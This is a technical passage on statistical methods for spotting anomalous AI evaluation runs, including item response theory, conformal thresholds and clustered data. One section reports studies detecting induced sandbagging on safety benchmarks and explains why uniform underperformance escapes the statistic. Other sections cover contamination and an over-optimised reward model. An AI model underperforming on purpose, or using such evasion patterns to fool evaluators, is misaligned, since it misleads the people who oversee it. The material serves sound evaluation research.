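The difficulties and discriminations are estimates as well, and strange test-takers can distort them. Braeken and van Laar (2025), in *Reducing Calibration Bias for Person Fit Assessment by Mixture Model Expansion*, call this calibration bias. It is a form of masking. Their remedy is to fit two groups at once, one that follows the item response formula and one that answers at random. The odds that a test-taker belongs to the random group are:

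(share of random responders / share of ordinary ones) × (probability of the pattern if random / probability if ordinary)

A model that answers at random, with a 50% chance of passing each of the four tasks, produces any given pattern with probability 1/16. Suppose 10% of models behave like this and the rest follow the four probabilities from our example. The odds that the model that passed only the hard tasks was answering at random are then (0.1/0.9) × (0.0625/0.0004) ≈ 17 to 1. For the model that passed only the easy tasks, they are about 1 to 75. However, this method requires a description of the strange group in advance, so it loses the main advantage of outlier detection.

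### Sandbagging on safety benchmarks

Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming or otherwise changing behaviour during a test. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether l_z can detect sandbagging. They collected answers from up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 questions and fitted the two-parameter formula to each benchmark separately.

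A single formula for all eight benchmarks would have worked badly because one underlying trait explained only 47% of the variation in the models' abilities across them, while three traits explained 77%. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a high score on one benchmark often went with a low score on another.

With so few models, the estimated discriminations were also unreliable. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted the formula to one half of the models and picked the 25 questions with the highest discriminations. When they refitted it to the other half, those questions kept 38% of their discrimination on average. Adding a penalty for extreme values raised the average to 76%.

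They ran the sandbagging test on 196 HarmBench requests. A pass means that the model refused, so "ability" here is strictness, and an easy item is a request that nearly every model refuses. To imitate sandbagging, they added an instruction telling the model that it was being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. They worded the instruction in three ways and applied it in three scopes:

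- Targeted: only to the category of harm where the model was weakest.
- Triggered: only to requests containing a certain phrase.
- Uniform: to every request.

The threshold for flagging a model was an l_z of −0.87 or lower, the 10th percentile among 171 models without the instruction. About 17 of those models would therefore also be flagged, and most flags would be false if sandbagging were rare. The 10th percentile of a standard normal distribution is −1.28, which is farther from zero, as we would expect if estimating ability had narrowed the distribution of l_z. Because of this difference, it was sensible to take the threshold from real models.

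| Wording of the instruction | Targeted | Triggered | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10 of 11 | 10 of 10 | 2 of 11 |
| Persona | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Incentive | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| All | 90% | 97% | 35% |

The statistic detected at least 80% of the targeted and triggered cases with every wording. But the groups are small, and 8 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate from about 44% to 97%.

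Targeted sandbagging produces a contradictory pattern because the model starts refusing requests in one category that equally strict models usually answer, but still answers requests elsewhere that those models usually refuse. Uniform sandbagging avoids this contradiction because it makes the model stricter on everything. It raised estimated strictness by a median of 1.69. If we add 1.69 to θ in our four-task example, the chances of refusal rise from 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.98, 0.96, 0.58 and 0.38. The order of difficulty stays the same, so the answers look like those of an ordinary, stricter model.

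More requests probably wouldn't solve this. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues repeated the test for the plain wording with only 100 requests. The statistic flagged all 11 targeted cases and one of the 11 uniform ones, almost the same result as with 196 requests.

An evaluator who knows how strict a model used to be can detect uniform sandbagging by checking whether its strictness has changed. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues re-estimated each model's strictness from 40 questions and compared it with the earlier estimate. This check flagged 84% of the uniform cases. Combining it with l_z, so that either test could flag a model, caught between 94% and 97% of cases in every scope, but the combination's false-positive rate is at least the 10% of l_z alone. The strictness check also needs an earlier estimate from when the model wasn't sandbagging. If the model has always sandbagged this way under test,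 the two estimates will agree.

These models followed an instruction, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues note that a model trained to sandbag, or one that varies its answers strategically, might be harder to catch. They also tested only changes that made models refuse more. The same reasoning suggests that l_z would flag a model that hides a skill by failing a few easy tasks while passing hard ones, but not one that imitates a weaker model throughout.

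### Single passes that look too good

A model that has seen the answers to only a few questions may have an ordinary l_z, because the other answers dilute the effect. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DualEval*, therefore examine each model-question pair separately. They used 18 models and several kinds of questions, including coding, mathematics and specialist knowledge. For questions with a right answer, they fitted the two-parameter formula and calculated a standardised residual:

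r = (x − P)/√(P(1 − P))

They add a small constant under the square root to avoid dividing by zero. For a pass, r is √((1 − P)/P), the same expression that gave a rare refusal's distance from the mean. A pass has a residual of 3 if its predicted chance was 10%, and 4.9 if it was 4%.

A residual of 4.9 here means only that a pass with a predicted chance of 4% occurred, although a value that large would be almost impossible under a normal distribution. If 1,000 pairs each have a 4% chance, about 40 will be legitimate passes with this residual. A threshold of 3.5 just flags every pass with a predicted chance below about 7.5%.

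To test the residuals, Li and colleagues changed some failures to passes, as if the models had learned the answers during training. They chose failures by weak models on questions that few models solved, and changed 0.5% to 5% of the grades. When they calculated the residuals with a formula fitted to the original grades, the AUROC was above 0.995 in all three subjects.

Altered grades were rare, so even a low false-alarm rate could produce more false alarms than there were altered grades. Li and colleagues therefore also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision as the evaluator lowers the threshold to catch more altered grades, and it was between 0.80 and 0.99. They ran a similar test on open-ended answers, which had quality scores instead of right or wrong grades, and raised some of the lowest scores. The AUROC was 0.93 to 0.98, but the area under the precision-recall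 curve fell as low as 0.28.

The test favoured the method in two ways. First, it had weak models passing hard questions, which produces the largest residuals. If a model has memorised a question that it already had a 50% chance of answering correctly, its residual is only 1. Second, the original grades included the same models' genuine failures on the questions that Li and colleagues later altered. An evaluator who tests a model for the first time has no genuine grades for that model to use as a reference.

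When Li and colleagues fitted the formula to the altered grades instead, the residuals still did better than chance but were less sensitive. A false pass makes the weak model look more able and the hard question look easier, and with only 18 models, one pass can change a question's estimated difficulty considerably. If this raised the predicted chance of a pass from 2% to 10%, for example, the residual would fall from 7 to 3. An evaluator can avoid this by keeping the parameters from an earlier, trusted set of answers and using them to check new ones.

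Li and colleagues also looked for large residuals in the unaltered grades. GPT-4.1, which ranked 16th of the 18 models in mathematics, correctly continued the sequence 2, 11, 23, 51, 119, although its predicted chance of doing so was only 4%, which gives a residual of 4.8. Puzzle collections contain many sequences like this, so the model may have seen the answer. But the question had four options, so a random guess has a 25% chance of being right, and with that predicted chance the residual would be only 1.7. Under the two-parameter formula, a weak enough model has almost no chance of passing, so the residual exaggerates the significance of lucky guesses. Li and colleagues call these cases candidates for contamination, not confirmed contamination.

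They suggest rewording the questions as a follow-up, since a model that has memorised an answer may fail when the wording changes. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, tested this on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. After correcting for any change in difficulty from the rewording, these models were about 19 percentage points more accurate on the original questions than on the reworded ones. For models trained only on legitimate practice questions, the difference was about −1 point.

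The correction matters because even clean models scored about 21 points worse on the reworded questions from HellaSwag, a benchmark about choosing the right ending for a text. The check also failed for models trained on the reworded questions, which scored about 9 points worse on the originals. Xiao and Cheng could detect these models only by comparing their scores on the reworded questions with their scores on entirely new ones.

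### A reward model that agrees with wrong answers

The predictions also depend on the answer key. If the key is wrong, a strong model that answers correctly is marked wrong, which makes its pattern look strange. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) used this effect to find wrong keys, and then used those keys to find a suspicious model.

They collected the answers of 114 models to nearly 21,000 questions from seven benchmarks. Their four-parameter formula adds a lower limit c, which allows for guessing, and an upper limit d, the chance that even an extremely strong model has of matching the key:

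P = c + (d − c)/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

For each question, the method compares how well the formula fits with d = 1 and with d = 0. If d = 0 fits better, stronger models match the answer key less often than weaker ones, so the key is probably wrong. Of the 200 questions with the strongest evidence for d = 0, 95% were mislabelled. That figure comes mainly from GPT-5.4's judgement of what several strong models said about each question, so it isn't independent of the disagreement the method measures.

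Models should rarely match a wrong answer key. Six of the 114 models were reward models, which developers use to score other models' answers during training. Land and Bikel looked at benchmarks where models choose the better answer, usually from two. On the questions with suspect keys, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with the key 78% of the time, while the other reward models agreed 38% of the time. Its agreement rate was also far outside the range of the ordinary language models. On factual multiple-choice questions, reward models showed no such tendency to match suspect keys.

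Land and Bikel consider two main explanations. The first is accidental contamination. Skywork's developers trained the model on 40 million pairs of answers from public collections, which may overlap with the sources of the benchmarks. The second is that the developers over-optimised for these benchmarks without training on the questions directly. For example, published benchmarks can influence what artificial training data developers create and which version of a model they release.

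A general weakness of reward models seems unlikely, because the other five did not behave this way. Land and Bikel also warn that a model might share a benchmark's labelling patterns for some other reason. The answers alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Comparing the training data with the suspect questions would help, but Skywork has not released the data for this version.

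## Setting the threshold when the data are not normal

The chi-squared and F limits for distances, like the formulas for Q, assume that ordinary runs follow a normal distribution. Evaluation data rarely do, so a limit meant to flag 1% of ordinary runs may flag several times as many, or none.

An evaluator can use a quantile plot to check whether the squared distances follow the chi-squared distribution that the threshold assumes. The evaluator sorts the n squared distances and plots the i-th smallest against the chi-squared quantile at (i − 0.5)/n, which is roughly its expected value if the data are normal. Normal data give points close to the diagonal. If the points on the right rise above the diagonal, ordinary runs lie farther out than the formula assumes, and the evaluator will flag too many. If they fall below it, the evaluator will flag too few.

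### Heavy tails

A t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom looks much like a normal distribution but produces extreme values more often. The table shows how many of 10,000 ordinary runs would fall beyond each limit, with limits measured in each distribution's own standard deviations.

| Limit | Normal | t with 5 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 455 | 493 |
| 3 standard deviations | 27 | 117 |
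| 4 standard deviations | 0.6 | 36 |
| 5 standard deviations | 0.006 | 13 |

At a limit of two standard deviations, the distributions give nearly the same number of false flags. At three, the evaluator gets more than four times the expected number, and at five, about 2,000 times. Heavy tails therefore increase false flags by the largest factor at strict limits, which evaluators need when they have thousands of runs. On the quantile plot, the 27th-largest squared distance would be about 18, where a normal distribution gives 9. To get back to 27 flags, the evaluator would have to raise the limit from 3 to about 4.3 standard deviations.

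### Skewed counts

Counts from agent runs can have an extremely long upper tail. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recorded 52,168 agent runs across many combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. Mean token use exceeded the median in 89 of the 90 combinations compared, and in the three most skewed, the mean was roughly seven to twelve times the median. In one combination, the 5% of runs that used the most tokens accounted for about 83% of the total.

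Suppose the logarithm of a run's token count follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The raw counts then have a mean of 1.65 times the median and a standard deviation of 2.16 times the median, so three standard deviations above the mean is 8.1 times the median. About 180 of 10,000 ordinary runs exceed that. The lower limit, three standard deviations below the mean, is negative, so the evaluator can never flag a run for being too short. On the quantile plot, the points start below the diagonal and then bend steeply above it.

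Taking logarithms solves this problem if the spread of the counts grows in proportion to their average. Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, ran five software tasks a total of 2,700 times with the model Kimi K3, varying the task description and the amount of reasoning. On logarithmic axes, the spread in dollars between repeated runs rose with the average cost at a slope of 1.08, where exact proportionality would give 1. The logarithm of cost therefore had about the same spread in cheap and expensive settings. Its typical standard deviation was 0.29 in natural logarithms, a factor of 1.34, so a run that costs three times the usual amount is about 3.8 standard deviations above the mean.

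The data may still have heavy tails after taking logarithms. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compared four runs of each problem and found that the most expensive generally cost about twice as much as the cheapest. If the logarithms followed a normal distribution with Smékal's spread, four runs would typically give a ratio of about 1.8, so the two results agree for ordinary runs. But Smékal also cites earlier work in which identical runs differed by a factor of up to 30. Under the same distribution, a difference that large between two runs would be more than eight standard deviations from zero. The studies used different models, but this is reason enough to draw the quantile plot again after taking logarithms.

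### Runs cut off at a limit

Most evaluations stop a run when it reaches a limit on tokens, steps or time. Suppose the logarithms of the token counts would follow a bell curve without a limit, but a token limit stops the longest 10% of runs. These runs all have the same token count, and its logarithm is only 1.45 standard deviations above the mean, so the count can't distinguish an agent stuck in a loop from one that had nearly finished.

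The limit also reduces the standard deviation, which brings the lower threshold closer to the mean. About 26 of 10,000 ordinary runs now fall below the threshold, instead of 13 or 14. The total false-positive rate is almost the same, but every flagged run is short. The quantile plot has a flat section that contains 10% of the points.

Evaluators should therefore identify these runs before fitting anything. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) lists several signs, such as a timeout error, a running time within about 5% of the budget, or a final message that announces an action the agent never took. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) gave agents 30 arithmetic problems and a calculator that sometimes returned wrong values. The model nemotron-3-ultra solved 20 problems and hit the step limit on the other ten, so it never submitted a wrong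 answer. The paper labels such runs censored, meaning that the record stops before the outcome is known.

How a run should be grouped also depends on why it stopped. According to *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), a step limit fixed in advance provides no evidence about the outcome beyond what the recorded steps already show. When a run ends because the scaffold couldn't parse the agent's output, the stop itself is evidence about the agent, so these runs belong in a separate group. An evaluator can compare a censored run with the opening steps of longer runs, but must recompute the features for every cut-off point.

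### Several strategies

Agents may solve the same task in different ways. Suppose half of them edit the code immediately and half write tests first, and the two groups' averages on some feature are six within-group standard deviations apart. The overall standard deviation is then √(1 + 3²) ≈ 3.16, so the three-standard-deviation limits lie about 6.5 within-group standard deviations beyond either group's average. Practically no ordinary run gets that far, but the limits also miss a run that is five within-group standard deviations beyond its group's average. On the quantile plot, the points are above the diagonal on the left, because hardly any runs are near the overall mean, and below it on the right.

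A small group has the opposite effect. If only 2% of agents write tests first, the limit falls inside their group and the evaluator flags nearly all of them. This raises the false-positive rate from 0.27% to about 2%, and the quantile plot jumps upward at the last 2% of points.

Fitting a separate mean and covariance to each group corrects both errors, but each group then needs enough reference runs of its own. With 50 features, the earlier rule of roughly eleven runs per feature requires about 570 runs for each of two groups. The evaluator also has to find the groups, and if cheating is common enough to form its own group, fitting that group separately will make the cheating runs look typical.

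Nearest-neighbour distances don't require fitting groups. In *On the True Distribution Approximation of Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding*, Ohashi, Honda and colleagues (2024) compared them with the Mahalanobis distance on machine translations. A translation system drew 100 sample translations of each sentence, then picked the candidate most similar to the samples. They measured how far a human translation lay from the samples and checked whether smaller distances went with better results. Across four language directions, the correlation was between 0.89 and 0.94 for the average distance to the 25 nearest samples, and between 0.49 and 0.89 for the Mahalanobis distance. Each correlation covered only a handful of sampling methods, so this is weak evidence that the normality assumption caused the difference.

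### Embeddings in a narrow region

Text embeddings often point in similar directions. Suppose that every embedding is the sum of a shared vector of length 3 and an individual vector of length 1 at right angles to it. Two texts whose individual vectors are at right angles to each other still have a cosine similarity of 9/10. Even if their individual vectors are exact opposites, the similarity is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. An evaluator who flags texts with a similarity below 0.7 would therefore flag none of them.

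The Mahalanobis distance subtracts the mean, which removes the shared part, but it often produces too many false positives instead. With 384 features, the 99% chi-squared limit for d² is 451 and the average is 384, so the limit on the distance itself is only 8% above its typical value. Any ordinary text that deviates from the mean by 10% more than usual in all directions will exceed it. On the quantile plot, the points form a line much steeper than the diagonal.

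Quantile plots in *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) show that image embeddings from two models had much heavier tails than a normal distribution, while those from a third were close to normal. For the models with heavy tails, the outlier score depended strongly on the length (norm) of the embedding. Images with short embeddings got low scores whether they were ordinary or not, which helps explain why such detectors can miss a plain black picture.

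Their remedy is to divide each embedding by its length before computing the mean and covariance. This improved detection consistently across 44 image models, but it discards any information in the length, and text embeddings may not benefit as much.

### Limits from held-out runs

An evaluator can avoid these assumptions about shape by comparing each new run with ordinary runs that played no part in fitting the detector. These are the calibration runs. If there are m of them, the conformal p-value of a new run is:

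p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as large)/(m + 1)

With 199 calibration runs, three of which score at least as high as the new run, p is 4/200 = 0.02.

The formula follows from an argument about ranks. Suppose the new run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, meaning that shuffling all m + 1 runs wouldn't change their joint distribution. If there are no ties, the new run is then equally likely to have any rank by score. The numerator is its rank from the top, so the probability that p is at most k/(m + 1) is exactly k/(m + 1). Ties can only make p larger. The 1 in the numerator counts the new run itself, and without it, p could be zero.

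An evaluator who flags runs with p ≤ 0.01 will therefore flag at most 1% of ordinary runs on average, regardless of how the scores are distributed or how crude the detector is. This guarantee depends on exchangeability, which can fail when runs are repeated attempts at the same task or when the scaffold has changed since calibration.

"On average" here means over many possible calibration sets, but an evaluator usually has only one. With 199 calibration runs, flagging at p ≤ 0.01 means flagging any run that scores above the second-highest calibration run. If the top two calibration runs happen to score low, the limit is too low for every later run. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) shows that, for continuous scores and a limit at the ℓ-th highest of m calibration scores, the false-positive rate follows a Beta(ℓ, m + 1 − ℓ) distribution. Here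 ℓ is 2, so the rate has a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of 0.7%, and there is about a 9% chance that it exceeds 2%. With 1,999 calibration runs, the standard deviation falls to about 0.2%.

Bates and colleagues also offer stricter p-values that remain valid for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%. In their example with 1,000 calibration runs, one version of the adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to 0.038, and the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to about 0.0046. With these larger p-values, the evaluator detects fewer anomalies.

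The calibration runs also need to be ordinary. If two of the 199 are undetected cases of cheating with very high scores, the 1% limit rises to the lower of their scores, and the evaluator will miss any later cheating run that scores at or below that limit.

### Testing many runs at once

An evaluator who tests 1,000 ordinary runs at the 1% level will flag about ten by chance. Even when some runs are anomalous, many of the flagged runs can be ordinary. The false discovery rate is the expected share of flagged runs that are ordinary, counted as zero when nothing is flagged. It differs from one minus precision because any real departure from the reference set, even a harmless one such as GPT-4o's chestnut facts, counts as a correct discovery.

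The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls this rate. To hold it to 5% among N runs, the evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05k/N, and flags the first k runs. Suppose ten runs have p-values of 0.001, 0.011, 0.012, 0.030 and six values above 0.2. The first four limits are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015 and 0.020. The third p-value is the last one below its limit, so the evaluator flags the first three runs, including the second, whose p-value is above its own limit.

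Conformal p-values are not independent, because they all use the same calibration runs. A calibration set with unusually low scores makes every p-value smaller. Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure still works on average over calibration sets if the ordinary runs are independent. This is not true of other methods, such as Fisher's test, which combines many p-values to decide whether a batch contains any anomaly. With large samples and three tested runs for every calibration run, a Fisher test meant to give 5% false alarms would give about 20%.

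A small calibration set creates a different problem because it limits how low a p-value can be. With 199 calibration runs, the minimum is 1/200 = 0.005. For 1,000 tested runs, the limit for the k-th smallest p-value is 0.05k/1,000, which reaches 0.005 only when k is 100. As Deng and Fu (2026) explain in *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets*, the procedure therefore flags either nothing or at least 100 runs. Those runs don't all need the minimum p-value, since 200 runs with p-values of 0.010 or less would also be enough. But if 20 runs show blatant cheating and the rest are ordinary, the evaluator will almost certainly flag no runs.

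To flag 20 runs, the evaluator needs p-values as low as 0.001, which requires 999 calibration runs. Flagging a single run requires 19,999 calibration runs.

Deng and Fu study how to avoid this minimum by replacing each p-value with a random number between it and the next lower possible value. In a simulation with 50 calibration runs and anomalies that scored 1.5 standard deviations higher on average, this raised the share of anomalies detected at the 5% level from 37% to 42%. Knowing the exact distribution of ordinary scores would have raised it to 44%. With 500 calibration runs, the replacement made almost no difference.

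The random numbers must be independent of the scores. In simulations with 19 calibration runs and 1,000 tests, giving the smallest numbers to the runs with the highest scores raised the false discovery rate from about 2.5% to more than 30%. Even when the numbers are independent, repeating the analysis can produce a different list of flagged runs.

Checking a run after every step is also multiple testing, because a long run has more chances to exceed the limit by chance. *E-valuator* (2025) describes tests for stopping failing runs early. In one comparison on mathematics problems, a verifier with calibrated probabilities stopped failing runs sooner but didn't keep false alarms at the intended rate.

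### Extreme-value limits

When calibration runs are scarce, an evaluator can estimate a strict limit by fitting a curve to the highest scores. The usual method is called peaks over threshold. It relies on a theorem that, for most common distributions, the amounts by which scores exceed a high enough starting threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. The steps are:

1. Choose a starting threshold t, such as the 98% quantile of n ordinary scores, and count the number of scores above it, Nₜ.
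2. Subtract t from each of those scores.
3. Fit the generalised Pareto distribution to the results, which gives a scale σ and a shape γ.
4. Choose the desired false-positive rate q, and calculate the limit:

limit = t + (σ/γ) × [(qn/Nₜ)^(−γ) − 1]

A positive γ means a heavy tail, and a γ of zero means a tail that falls off exponentially. *When lookout sees crackle* (2026) notes that γ is negative when the data have a finite upper bound, as token counts do under a token limit. Runs that pile up exactly at that limit would still distort the fit, so the evaluator should remove them before fitting.

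Suppose that 200 of 10,000 ordinary scores exceed a starting threshold of 5, and that the fit gives σ = 1 and γ = 0.2. For a false-positive rate of one in 1,000, the limit is 5 + 5 × (0.05^(−0.2) − 1) ≈ 9.1. If γ were 0.4, the limit would be 10.8. For a rate of one in 100,000, the limit would be about 23 with γ = 0.2 and about 55 with γ = 0.4. The farther the evaluator extrapolates beyond the data, the more the result depends on γ, which is hard to estimate from a few scores.

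*A Framework for End-to-End Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Transportation Networks* (2019) follows a common recommendation to start at the 98% quantile and set q between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000. With 1,000 reference runs, that leaves only 20 scores for the fit. A higher starting threshold reduces bias (*Beyond Static Thresholds*, 2025) but leaves even fewer scores. The fit can also fail outright, as it did for some of the methods in *Accurate and fast anomaly detection in industrial processes and IoT environments* (2024).

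Fitting the tail can also make real anomalies look like ordinary extremes. *Extreme Value Modelling of Feature Residuals for Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Graphs* (2024) reports that the method often finds no anomalies at all, and counts this as an advantage because it keeps false positives low. For an evaluator looking for rare cheating, finding no anomalies could equally mean that the scores used for the fit included cheating runs, which made the tail look heavier.

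### A valid threshold for a poor score

All these methods control how many ordinary runs the evaluator flags, but they can't make a score better at separating ordinary runs from anomalous ones. If an evaluator scores every run with a random number, the conformal p-values are still valid and a 1% limit flags 1% of ordinary runs, but it also flags only 1% of the runs that cheated. With these scores, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would keep its guarantee by flagging nothing at least 95% of the time.

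Müller and Hein tested Mahalanobis distance detectors on embeddings from two image classifiers. They set each detector's threshold to reject 5% of ordinary images, then tested it on images from unfamiliar categories. The detector missed 31% of the unfamiliar images with one classifier's embeddings and 58% with the other's, although the second classifier was more accurate on ordinary images.

Deng and Fu's simulation shows the same limitation when the distribution of ordinary scores is known exactly. When anomalies score 1.5 standard deviations higher on average, the AUROC is about 0.86, but the evaluator catches only 44% of them at a 5% false-positive rate and about 20% at 1%. More calibration runs can't raise those detection rates, so the evaluator would have to accept more false positives or find features that better separate anomalous runs from ordinary ones.

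## Runs that depend on each other and baselines that move

Most of the formulas so far assume that runs are independent. But attempts at the same task tend to have similar lengths, so 500 runs can carry far less information about what is typical than 500 independent ones. A reference set can also go out of date while the evaluator is still using it.

### Why runs resemble one another

The most common cause is repetition. Ten attempts at one task share its difficulty, its instructions and any fault in its grading.

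Runs of different tasks often share a system prompt, a scaffold and a set of tools. If a search tool fails for an hour, every run in that hour will look odd in the same way. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) list rate limits, retry rules and timeouts among the things that make an agent's results vary. They also counted timeouts as wrong answers, as many evaluators do, so an outage would show up as a burst of failures.

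Each step in a run depends on the earlier ones because the agent reads its own history. Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that this kind of history makes exchangeability hard to justify.

Models can also be related. Ten fine-tuned versions of one base model probably behave alike in many ways, and if the correlation between them is 0.9, testing all ten gives little more information than testing one. Agents that exchange messages can copy one another's mistakes. If one agent passes a wrong answer to four others, the same error appears in five transcripts.

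### What ten attempts are worth

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike runs of the same task are. It is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks:

ρ = between-task variance / (between-task variance + within-task variance)

Attempts at the same task are no more alike than attempts at different tasks when ρ is 0, and all give the same value when ρ is 1.

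Suppose an evaluator runs 50 tasks ten times each, and the correlation ρ between runs of the same task is 0.6. The variance of an average over m runs of one task is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent runs, a factor called the design effect. Here it is 1 + 9 × 0.6 = 6.4, so the 500 runs estimate a mean about as well as 500/6.4 ≈ 78 independent runs would. An evaluator who treats the runs as independent will calculate a standard error that is too small by a factor of √6.4 ≈ 2.5.

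Spreading the same 500 runs over more tasks helps a lot:

| Tasks | Runs per task | Design effect | Equivalent independent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 6.4 | 78 |
| 100 | 5 | 3.4 | 147 |
| 250 | 2 | 1.6 | 313 |
| 500 | 1 | 1 | 500 |

Adding more attempts at the same 50 tasks hardly helps. Each task can contribute the equivalent of at most 1/ρ ≈ 1.67 independent runs, so the total cannot exceed about 83.

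A correlation of 0.6 is realistic. Mustahsan and colleagues ran agents on two benchmarks, usually with 64 attempts per question. The ρ for answer correctness ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, which tests reasoning and tool use, and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which requires combining facts from several documents. With ρ in the GAIA range, 500 runs made up of ten attempts at each of 50 tasks would be equivalent to between 63 and 134 independent runs.

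The lowest ρ came from GPT-4o on GAIA's hardest questions, where it was right only 6.6% of the time. GPT-5 was right 44.2% of the time on the same questions, and its ρ was 0.63. Here the stronger agent was also more consistent, so each repeated attempt added less information. These correlations are between right and wrong answers, and those for token counts or embeddings may be quite different, so an evaluator should estimate ρ separately for each feature.

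Mustahsan and colleagues recommend adding tasks before adding attempts. In their example, 400 runs spread over 100 tasks give a standard error 68% lower than 400 runs on ten tasks. However, the confidence interval formula earlier in their paper divides by the total number of runs, as if the runs were independent. The resulting interval would be much too narrow for a conclusion about tasks in general. It would be wide enough for a conclusion about only the tasks in the test, because the differences between those tasks would then not be sampling error.

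Asking a language-model scanner the same question ten times has the same weakness, because a scanner that misreads a transcript once will probably misread it again. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven open-weight models judge whether answers to reasoning questions matched a reference answer. Each model judged each answer ten times, under three versions of the prompt. On the easier part of their data, the correlation between repeated judgments was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten judgments carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

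Dependence isn't always a problem, though, and an evaluator can easily check whether it is by comparing ordinary standard errors with *cluster-robust* ones, which allow for any correlation within a group. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) made this comparison for people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers, grouping the votes by prompt. The prompts were hardly ever reused, and the median ratio between the two kinds of standard error was 1.000.

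### Covariances and limits need their own calculation

The figure of 78 applies to estimating a mean. Outlier detection also needs estimates of covariances and extreme quantiles, and the same 500 runs provide a different amount of information about each.

A variance depends on squared deviations. If the data follow a bell curve and two runs of a task have a correlation of 0.6, their squared deviations have a correlation of 0.6² = 0.36. The design effect for a variance is therefore 1 + 9 × 0.36 = 4.24, which makes the 500 runs equivalent to about 118 independent runs. Each entry of the covariance matrix has its own design effect, because each feature has its own correlation between runs. Under the earlier rule of roughly eleven runs per feature, an evaluator with 50 features needs about 570 independent runs. If all the features had a correlation of 0.6, the evaluator would need about 2,400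 runs, on 240 tasks.

For a 99% limit, the effective sample size depends on how often runs exceed the limit together. If the data are normal and runs of the same task have a correlation of 0.6, the chance that one run exceeds the limit rises from 1% to about 19% when another run of that task does. The resulting design effect is about 2.6, so the 500 runs are equivalent to roughly 190 independent ones.

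That is more than 78, but only about five of 500 ordinary runs exceed a 99% limit. In real data, all five could come from one unusually hard task, and the limit would then depend almost entirely on that task. A design effect calculated from a bell curve does not account for this.

The same clustering affects the list of flagged runs. Ten flags on ten attempts at one task may have a single cause, such as a broken tool, so a reviewer should count them as one finding until the transcripts show otherwise. The guarantee that Bates and colleagues proved for the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure requires ordinary runs to be independent, so it doesn't cover this case. An evaluator can meet this requirement by testing one randomly chosen run per task.

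Subtracting each task's mean from its runs removes the differences in average between tasks. If every task has the same spread, the 500 runs then give 450 independent pieces of information about it, because estimating the 50 task means uses up 50. But some tasks allow many more approaches than others, so the spread often differs too.

The subtraction also matters when measuring the correlation itself. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) compares groups of repeated agent runs within each task and subtracts each task's mean before combining the tasks. Otherwise, differences between tasks would count as differences between the groups, and the combined correlation would be higher than the correlation in any single task.

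### Split by task, not by run

Evaluators often fit a detector on one part of the reference set and choose its threshold on the rest. If they divide the runs at random, information leaks from one part to the other because nearly every task has runs in both. With ten runs per task and an even split, the chance that all ten runs of a task land in the same part is about 0.2%.

Suppose a detector scores each run by the distance from its embedding to the nearest other embedding. Each embedding is the sum of a part shared by all runs of the same task, with squared length 0.6, and a part specific to the run, with squared length 0.4. All these parts are orthogonal to one another. Two runs of the same task are then √(0.4 + 0.4) ≈ 0.89 apart, and two runs of different tasks are √2 ≈ 1.41 apart.

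When an evaluator splits the data by run, the nearest neighbour of each held-out run is another attempt at the same task, at a distance of 0.89. The evaluator sets the threshold just above that distance. The detector then flags every run of a new task, because the nearest neighbours of those runs are 1.41 away.

If the evaluator instead keeps all ten runs of a task on the same side of the split, the held-out runs are also 1.41 from their nearest neighbours, and the threshold is right for new tasks. The detector becomes less sensitive, but it was more sensitive under the other split only because it could compare each held-out run with other runs of the same task, which it can't do for a new task. Splitting by run makes sense only if the evaluator will score nothing but further attempts at the same tasks.

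Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, apply a strict version of this rule. They study how many benchmark questions an auditor must check to discover that a model saw some of them in training. All the outputs the auditor draws for one question count as a single observation. They also split the data by question or source document into three parts, for training the detector, estimating how well it works and running the audit. Near-duplicates of a question count as the same question.

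Counting repeated outputs as separate questions can make an audit look far more powerful than it is. Suppose the detector's score differs by one standard deviation, on average, between questions the model has seen and questions it hasn't. Under Shihab and colleagues' approximate formula, an auditor with m questions would detect a share of seen questions as small as 2.486/√m 80% of the time at the 5% level. With 100 questions, that share is about 25%. An auditor who drew ten outputs per question and set m to 1,000 would wrongly expect to detect a share of about 8%. The extra outputs may make each question's score more accurate, but the audit still has only 100 questions. The formula is only a rough guide, because it was unreliable in Shihab and colleagues' own tests when it called for few questions.

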